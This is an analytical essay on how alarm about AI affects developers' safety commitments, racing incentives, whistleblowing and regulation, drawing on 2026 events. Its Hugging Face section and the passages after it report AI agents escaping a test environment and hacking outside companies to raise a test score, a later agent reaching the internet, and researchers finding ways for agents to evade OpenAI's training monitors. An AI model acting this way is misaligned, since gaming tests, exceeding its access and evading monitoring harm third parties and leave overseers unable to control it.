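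People also choose where to work. Amodei led a faction at OpenAI that pressed for safety, and Alexander writes that it usually lost to a rival faction around the company's president, Greg Brockman. In 2017 Amodei hired an adviser who proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid a dangerous race. The adviser recalled that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI would raise money and win. Amodei and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. If worried people gather in one company, that company may well become more careful, but the one they left may become less so. Comparing the two will then exaggerate how much more careful alarm has made the industry as a whole.

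Outsiders also cannot see most of what they would need to judge how careful a developer is. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a safety test or shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. They propose that independent auditors see confidential records, interview staff, and periodically review slower-moving matters such as safety culture. Until auditors do this, comparisons of developers will favour companies that write good documents.

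### How written promises changed

Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems. Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training if it did not have safeguards ready for a model's abilities. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, under which it would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower.

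OpenAI loosened its safety framework in April 2025. It stopped formally tracking persuasion as a danger, and it reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It kept a rule that a model with "critical" abilities needs safeguards during development as well as at release, which became important in 2026.

Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its safety policy. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, before it was certain that the model required them. Days earlier, it had narrowed the range of insiders whose theft attempts its security had to withstand. In February 2026 it dropped the policy's central promise, which was to stop training unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It promised instead to publish regular reports on its models' risks, with some outside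 review. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors pressed ahead.

Amodei had published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he hoped would jolt people awake, only a month earlier, so the company's public alarm was rising as its strictest promise disappeared. Kaplan doubted that a pause by one company would reduce the danger, but he did not argue that the danger had shrunk. Witte's model predicts that this kind of doubt will stop fear from turning into precaution. The doubt also suited a company with a great deal to gain from carrying on, and the public record does not show whether the doubt or the potential gain mattered more.

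Anthropic held a model back that spring. On 7 April it revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company offered the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, and waited two months before launching a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards. Two months of lost sales is a real sacrifice in this industry, although a company also attracts attention by calling its product too dangerous to sell.

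The risk reports that replaced the old promise are useful only if they are accurate. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's August report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR had access to internal data for its paper, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had reached its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

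Anthropic understated the acceleration of AI inside the company while its leader was warning the world about accelerating AI. Sincere alarm about a danger in general evidently doesn't guarantee that a company will measure it accurately. But Anthropic also gave outsiders the access they needed to dispute its account, a precaution that few companies in any industry take voluntarily.

Stelling and colleagues found that other developers had weakened commitments too, often without a clear justification. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like a pause, and several measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released, so if one developer lowers its standards, others can follow. California now requires large developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each breach of their own terms. This may strengthen commitments, but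 it may also weaken them by giving developers a reason to keep the terms vague.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios, they did it to score higher on a test of their cybersecurity skills. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that thousands of agents got out and hundreds joined the attack on Hugging Face. The hack did real damage, so it was a near miss only compared with the much larger disaster that more capable agents that behave the same way might cause.

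Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that in the weeks before the breach OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several indications that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. This resembles NASA's treatment of the eroded seals. It also shows that a general fear of AI does little to make people notice a particular fault. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, yet his company overlooked what its agents were doing that summer. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributed the breach partly to difficult tasks that gave agents no safe way to give up, and to the coverage of its safeguards during internal tests.

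Altman said the Hugging Face hack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He had been a leading advocate of faster development, but he later told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. In late July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. On 18 August it announced that it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

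That was probably, in part, fear turning into precaution within days. But Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* gives a second reason for the August measures, namely that tests suggested a forthcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" abilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI's own framework required safeguards during the development of such a model, whether or not anyone was afraid. Company representatives told journalists that the measures were not a direct response to the breach, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face*. They attributed the measures partly to Astra's abilities and partly to the general pace of progress. A company facing angry victims and possible lawsuits has reasons to say this, so the statement isn't conclusive. The two-week pause in July is easier to attribute to the breach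 than the longer hold on the largest run.

The August measures also failed to prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent under test gained unauthorised access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for the second time in under three months. It said it would resume only after closing the gap and attacking its own system to look for others. Kahn took this as a sign that the earlier improvements were insufficient. It may equally be a sign that OpenAI had become quicker to stop, since this time it paused over a single agent that had sent queries to a chatbot.

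Some changes outlasted the pauses. At the end of September, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that the company now monitored every training run and had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing power away from training, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). That is an expensive precaution for a frontier developer. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, tested the monitoring for three weeks with deep access, and METR reported in October that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid it. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning at all, but it then started doing so for its most capable models.

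OpenAI was less forthcoming with some of the victims. According to the Australian government, the company took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the country's health-care system. OpenAI also went ahead with the model that had worried it, releasing GPT-6 Astra by November. Within weeks it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least of the models in Gray Swan's tests. The fright may have led to better training as well as more monitoring, but a single low score, with no comparable figure from before July, can't show that training improved.

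Altman and his staff had heard warnings about uncontrolled AI for years, but the company changed more in the ten weeks after the breach than it seems to have changed in response to those warnings. The breach exposed a specific fault in the company's own systems that its engineers could fix, and it embarrassed the company publicly. Speeches about the end of the world don't come with a specific fault to fix, so this case is weak evidence about how much tone affects developers' caution.

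### Showing developers the harm

Experiments can separate the effect of a vivid warning from everything else that follows an accident. Farsight, a tool that Zijie Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, appears beside the screen where someone writes instructions for a language model. If a designer is drafting a tool that summarises patients' notes, Farsight displays news stories about similar products that went wrong. It also lists possible harms and who might suffer them, and the designer can edit this list.

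Wang and colleagues tested the tool on 42 people who build prototypes of AI products. Afterwards, the participants were better at identifying the possible harms of a new product without help, and they said the tool made them think more about users and about harms beyond the immediate ones. The researchers did not follow the products to see whether anyone added a safeguard or abandoned an idea.

The same limit applies to BLIP, which gathers accounts of the undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles. Rock Yuren Pang and colleagues tested it in the same year with fifteen computer science researchers, who could list more consequences, and more varied ones, than when they relied on memory or an ordinary web search.

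In 2025, Pooja Rao and colleagues tested RiskRAG, a tool that uses records of about 600 real incidents to write a report on a particular AI model's risks and how to reduce them. Their study came closer to a real decision, because it asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose a model for a given application. Those with the new reports chose more carefully. But this was still an exercise, so participants didn't risk losing customers by choosing the safer model.

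General appeals to conscience have had less effect. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers a series of ethical dilemmas from their field, and told some of them to consider their profession's code of ethics. Their answers did not differ detectably from the others'. Farsight may have done better because it shows a particular product hurting a particular person, while a code contains general principles. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because the Farsight research measured whether people saw harms and the 2018 study measured what they said they would do.

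The best evidence that designs change comes from a grant programme at Stanford University. Michael Bernstein and colleagues required applicants for AI research grants to describe how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A panel then discussed the answer with them, and nobody received funds until the process was complete. After a year, 58% of the researchers whom Bernstein's group surveyed or interviewed felt that the process had influenced their project's design, though the sample was so small that the true share could be anywhere between 37% and 77%.

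These are the researchers' own reports, and there was no comparison group. The programme also combined reflection on harm with the power to withhold a grant, and that power could account for much of the result. Engineers who are shown a list of possible harms may well remember it, but whether they change the product will depend on who has the authority to delay the release and how much time they have before it.

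### Can worried staff speak up?

The engineers who objected to the *Challenger* launch could say what they thought, but employees of AI companies have sometimes risked losing money by doing so. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and threatened to take away shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that spring, refused although it could have cost him $2 million, as Alexander notes. When the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman apologised and OpenAI released former staff from them. Anthropic then admitted that some of its agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. Its October 2024 policy ruled out any that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

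In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed publicly. He was still a research scientist there in 2026, when he put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His case suggests that employees can voice alarm about AI in general and keep their jobs. Revealing that a particular test went badly is riskier, because it exposes the employer and may break a duty of confidence.

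California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, deals with this second kind of disclosure. It forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to give those employees a way to report anonymously within the company. The protection applies to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who finds a problem while training a model.

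Formal rights of this kind don't closely track how alarmed a company's leader is about AI. When the Future of Life Institute published its July 2025 index, only OpenAI, the company with the worst recent history of silencing people, had published its whistleblowing policy in full. It probably did so more because of the scandal over its exit agreements than because of Altman's views on extinction. A published policy is also weak evidence that staff use it. A company may receive few reports because its staff are afraid to make them, as in some of the hospital units Edmondson studied. The kind of interviews Brundage and colleagues recommend would help to show whether this is the case.

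Staff who fail to persuade their company to be more careful can resign. Jan Leike, joint head of the OpenAI team that worked on controlling future AI, left in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic within the month. OpenAI disbanded the team, to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) describes a similar protest by an Anthropic researcher, so having an alarmed leader does not prevent such protests. These departures draw attention to a problem, and people who give up large sums to leave are hard to accuse of hype. However, the company also loses the person most likely to object to its next release.

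## Can alarm speed up AI development?

Researchers who resign because they think their employer is careless often go on to build AI somewhere else. People frightened by AI founded several of the largest developers, hoping to reach powerful AI before someone they trusted less. So a warning can lead to new competitors, even if it slows some existing developers.

Alarm can give developers a reason to speed up or slow down, depending partly on whether they fear losing to a rival or causing an accident. Many warnings about AI encourage both fears.

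### Companies founded out of fear

Shane Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and told an interviewer in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May he told Elon Musk by email that he thought its development almost certainly couldn't be stopped, and that in that case it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, Musk and several others launched OpenAI in December.

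The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. It is better evidence of motive than a press release, because Altman wrote it in private. But he wanted Musk's support, and Musk already distrusted Google, so Altman had a reason to stress the point.

Within two years of starting OpenAI, its founders feared each other too. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that the company existed to prevent a dictatorship based on AI, and that the control he was demanding could make him the dictator. Musk left the board a few months later. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, and he incorporated xAI the same month.

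Dario Amodei's path was similar. Alexander recounts that in July 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies let safety slide, and hoped to make them cooperate. Less than four years later, he and several colleagues founded another competitor, Anthropic. In 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, speaking of OpenAI, that they "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously".

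These people founded companies because they were alarmed and also believed that nobody could stop the technology and that they would handle it better than the people ahead of them. Others were just as alarmed and stopped building. Alexander lists Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a non-profit to research AI safety. Nobody has counted how many people started building AI out of alarm and how many stopped, but a handful of founders with billions of dollars may matter more than a larger number of people who leave.

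Defenders of these companies reply that someone else would have built the technology anyway. Researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and Google had a capable chatbot by 2021. One company's restraint also did little to prevent a race. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting one off, but the race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

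But Google had also kept its chatbot from the public, and it hurried out a competing product only after ChatGPT appeared. So OpenAI, which Altman and Musk had founded out of distrust of Google, pushed Google to move faster. Powerful chatbots would probably have arrived without OpenAI, but perhaps a year or more later, and there is no way to measure the delay.

The founders' other defence is that they brought safety research with them. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Amodei among them, showed how to train an AI system from people's judgements of its behaviour. They meant the method partly as a step towards safer AI. It later helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use, so it probably made AI safer and also helped it spread faster.

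In his own defence, Amodei argues in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top" by making rivals copy its precautions. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did, which fits his account, though OpenAI may already have been preparing one. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

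He has also called the two companies' separate histories almost a side-by-side experiment. Unlike groups in a real experiment, though, the companies compete with each other for customers and staff. Each has changed how fast the other moves, so the comparison cannot show how fast either would have moved alone.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to help explain why careful people might still race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability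 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others choose, and economists call the resulting set of choices a Nash equilibrium.

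Suppose there are two teams, with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, and Team A's capability turns out to be 1.2 and Team B's 0.8.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose complete safety. Giving up one percentage point of safety would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point, which would add 0.005 to its expected payoff. But the team already has an even chance of winning, and a win would now carry a 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Neither team gains anything by reducing safety, so Team A wins safely.

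If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team can see that it will probably lose unless it takes risks. Each team then does best by setting its safety level at half its capability, so A chooses 0.6 and B chooses 0.4. A still wins, but with a 40% chance of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, A knows that B is only 0.4 behind. As long as A's safety is above 0.4, B can overtake it by taking fewer precautions and still have some chance of success, and B prefers that to letting A win. So A lowers its safety to 0.4. B could now draw level only by abandoning all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it gives up. The chance of disaster has risen to 60%.

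The result depends on how close the teams are. If A's capability is 1.8 and B's is 0.3, A chooses a safety level of 0.9 when it knows only its own capability, and complete safety once it sees how far behind B is. Information helps in that case, but on average it does harm. For *μ* = 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities:

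| Number of teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, *e* = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

A third team raises the danger in every column, so someone who founds a company because the existing ones frighten her may increase the risk she is worried about. But an extra team can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners, because a highly capable team is then more likely to win and has less need to cut corners.

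Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams should merge where possible. OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 charter. If a careful project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead.

The model's percentages are illustrative. It is more useful for showing which changes make a race more or less dangerous than for forecasting how dangerous a race will be. The model has a single race with a single winner, whereas companies release AI systems every few months and a company in fourth place can still cause harm. The teams in the model also know exactly how much danger each precaution removes, which no AI developer does.

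### Two fears with opposite effects

The following applies Armstrong and colleagues' model to warnings, which they did not write about. In the model, enmity is the loss a team expects if a rival succeeds divided by the loss it expects from a disaster, with both losses measured against the team's own success. Alarm can change either loss.

Suppose two developers each value their own success at 100 points, the other's success at 50 and a disaster at 0. Compared with its own success, a rival's success is 50 points worse for a developer and a disaster is 100 points worse, so *e* is 0.5. If the developers know each other's capabilities and *μ* is still 2, the chance of disaster is 23%.

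A speaker then persuades both developers that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, at −100 points. They would now lose 200 points from a disaster and still only 50 from a rival's success, so *e* falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster falls to 12%. If she instead persuades them that a rival's success would be worth nothing, the two losses are equal, so *e* rises to 1 and the chance of disaster rises to 42%. If she persuades them of both, they would lose 100 points from a rival's success and 200 from a disaster, so *e* is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 23%, as they were before she spoke.

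Warnings about AI often combine the fear that authoritarian rivals will get ahead with the fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Semafor summarised Amodei's January 2026 essay as a call for democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In July 2026, Amodei stressed the danger that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than the United States, according to the software developer Simon Willison. He signed a statement about slowing AI down in the same month. Both fears may be justified, but listeners who take them equally seriously have no clear reason to speed up or slow down.

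Fear of accidents can also make a developer hurry if it thinks its rivals are careless. In the example, both developers take the warning seriously, and each knows that the other does. But a developer that expects its rival to ignore the warning has less to gain from letting the rival win, because the rival would probably cause the disaster. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic reasoned similarly. A warning about accidents therefore slows a race more reliably when every competitor believes it and can see that the others do.

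### The language of an arms race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race between countries is risky even if no race is under way. People who think that one side must win and the other lose are less willing to discuss risks openly or share safety research, and talk of a race may start a real one. They distinguished this danger from those of a real race, in which developers skimp on safety and countries may fight, and from the danger of one winner holding too much power. They recommended describing AI as a shared project for the common good.

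This argument is mainly conceptual, but it has some historical support. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and the United States expanded its missile programme. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead. The United States had earlier started the Manhattan Project for fear of a German atomic bomb, and continued it after Germany's defeat. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, drew a comparison with that project in 2026 and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

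Neither case shows that milder language would have prevented the build-up. The Soviet Union was hostile, and American officials who knew little about its missiles had some reason to assume the worst. Talk of a race may also be accurate. If a rival is building a dangerous technology quickly, people have to decide how to respond whether or not they call it a race.

Experiments on this claim are rare. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly assigned people to read a nationalist message about AI, a message about the risk of war, a message about humanity's common interests, or no message. Everyone then rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that worsened an arms race. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States gave up some of its advantages. The messages did little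 to change people's preferences.

That result is weak evidence against Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. Reading a single paragraph may affect people much less than hearing years of speeches, and officials may respond differently from the public. Americans have also heard far more about Chinese AI since 2018. A better test for 2026 would give officials or engineers the same facts about Chinese AI, with or without the language of a race, then ask them to choose between an earlier release and another month of safety tests.

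### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In 2026 developers themselves argued that competition prevents caution. In June Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development worldwide, which Axios describes as a first for a frontier developer. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of several developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. By the next day 1,224 people had signed it, and the total later passed 1,300. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind.

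The signatories worried that AI would soon automate AI research, and that its abilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a slowdown, not a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

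Their explanation was that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals and may not make the world any safer. Experts told Nolan that the companies therefore wanted a neutral, government-backed body to verify any slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone. Such a body would address the problem that teams face in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where they know each other's capabilities but cannot make binding promises about safety.

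The signatories were a small minority of their companies' staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided early signatures by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. By Trask's count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers were more likely to sign than these averages suggest, since the totals include other staff, such as salespeople and lawyers. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed.

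The organisers attracted these signatories with mild language. They wrote that a much better future was possible but "not guaranteed", and did not mention extinction. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone, called this soft-pedalling. He argued that if experts disagreed as sharply about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it, and its engineers would not begin by promising better commutes. Mowshowitz agreed that the danger was worse than the wording suggested, but thought blunter language would have attracted fewer signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

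### What companies did by December 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training in July and slowed more of it in August without waiting for governments to step in, contrary to what we would expect if the signatories were right. *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that in one week of August, OpenAI cut the computing power for models in the class of its forthcoming Astra by 59.2%. It gave its other models 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the cut, so the slowdown was narrower than it sounded. OpenAI also spent money on safety monitoring, which it estimated added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered, according to *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026).

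In August, Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that companies still had no formal agreement to slow down. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Within days, Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved safety well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared standards. In a letter, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws asked developers to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). Altman told his staff that he was considering a voluntary pause in coordination with rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

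Amodei set out the fullest plan in his September essay. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He called current models a "gold mine" and believed that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He thought the work was urgent because a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

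He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because competition law might forbid such a deal. Finally, democracies would seek a mutually verifiable agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

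The plan fits the race model well. Outside evaluators would let rivals see how careful a company was, and a joint limit would let the company be careful without losing its lead. But Amodei also wanted to preserve America's lead over authoritarian states, which limits how far he would slow down unless they did too. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. In the model, the further ahead a leader is, the more careful it can be without losing its lead, so Amodei could be sincere and still have been more willing to propose this from first place than from fourth.

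On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that provides for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation. The accord set no limit on the speed of AI development, and OpenAI presented a range of new products the same day. In October Altman presented three pacing proposals to his staff, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that he would struggle to get all the developers to agree on one. The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small part of what the signatories had requested.

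On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November until at least January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later ones more capable. *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (爱范儿, 2026) reports that the company planned to move more than 100 technical staff from building capabilities to safety work. The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed industry limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got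 around its safeguards and reached the internet.

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before it announced the delay, and its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Many things affect a share price, but the rise seems inconsistent with the idea that investors punish any company that slows down alone.

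The delay's effect is small compared with Anthropic's speedup. If METR is right that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed, even stopping all progress for 6 weeks would leave Anthropic improving its models about 1.8 times as fast as before over the year. The actual loss would be smaller because its other research continues.

By December the two most vocal companies had each slowed part of their work without waiting for rivals, which contradicts the strongest reading of the July statement. Fear of rivals may still have limited how much they slowed. Amodei's first reason for rejecting a full stop was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A developer that takes this fear seriously can delay its work by a few weeks for safety, but not by a year.

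## Do legislators and regulators act on warnings about AI?

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* addressed the US government because a government can slow every company under its jurisdiction at once. Between 2023 and 2026, governments responded to warnings like theirs with summits, declarations and many bills, but made far fewer rules that companies have to obey. The US government's most forceful intervention, in June 2026, came after an AI model had demonstrated its capabilities.

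### How a warning becomes a law

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed that a government acts only when three things come together. Officials have to see a situation as a problem they should deal with, somebody has to have worked out a practical solution, and the politics has to be favourable, which depends on elections, the public mood and organised interests. Kingdon thought these three develop separately and meet only in brief "policy windows", which often close before anyone uses them.

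An accident can create an opportunity to change policy. Political scientists call such an accident a focusing event, and the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes these events as sudden, rare and harmful. They don't always lead to policy change. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, summarises research by Thomas Birkland, who found that the effect depends on whether people already care about the subject, whether the cause and the harm are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to campaign. A chemical spill with one obvious polluter meets these conditions better than a software fault that few people understand.

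Later researchers divided Kingdon's policy window into an agenda window and a decision window. During an agenda window, officials accept that they should act and often commit publicly to doing so. They need enough votes during a decision window, when anyone with a veto can stop them. A warning can open an agenda window by itself, but it is much less useful in a decision window, where legislators who agree about the danger may still disagree about who should inspect the companies.

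### Rules made in a panic

Even when a warning leads to a law, the law may be aimed at the wrong thing. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) bases its explanation of this on the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. News about a danger makes examples easier to recall, so more people worry and talk about it, which makes the examples easier still to recall. Some people join in because they assume that others must know something, and some who have doubts keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Kuran and Sunstein called the combined process an availability cascade.

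Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, that the city had allowed to grow around a dump containing 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The old canal overflowed after heavy rain in 1976, and newspapers began to report residents' fears. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found low levels of carcinogens in basements but did not consider them threatening. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, organised petitions and protests and kept the story in the news for two years. In 1980 the press published a leaked study, not yet reviewed by other scientists, that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Residents then held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of about 700 families, in addition to the 239 the state had already agreed to move.

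Congress passed the Superfund law that year, with $1.6 billion to clean up abandoned waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Reviewers later discredited the chromosome study, and follow-up research found no abnormal pattern of illness. Kuran and Sunstein concluded that the country had spent a huge amount of money on a danger that nobody had shown to be serious. That is a little too confident, since a neighbourhood of about a thousand families is too small to reveal a modest rise in a rare disease. Kuran and Sunstein also accepted that such campaigns often do good by forcing officials to deal with long-neglected problems.

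Love Canal also fits Kingdon's account. The EPA had been drafting a law on waste sites before the story broke, so Congress had a proposal ready to pass when the public became frightened. The quality of a rule made in a panic may therefore depend heavily on what officials prepared beforehand.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses a similar argument to explain why Anthropic did not press for strict rules earlier. Amodei writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, and planned to use the information to design stricter laws. This reasoning is convenient for a company that would have had to obey them. It is also weaker for AI than for Love Canal, because some of the accidents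 that worry Amodei would do most of their harm before anyone could legislate.

As remedies, Kuran and Sunstein proposed having scientists review the evidence, requiring a comparison of costs and benefits, and giving civil servants more protection from public pressure. These work best for hazards with a long record, such as waste sites, where a cost-benefit analysis can use decades of data on illness. An analysis of an AI catastrophe has to start from a guess at the odds.

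### What officials do with stories and statistics

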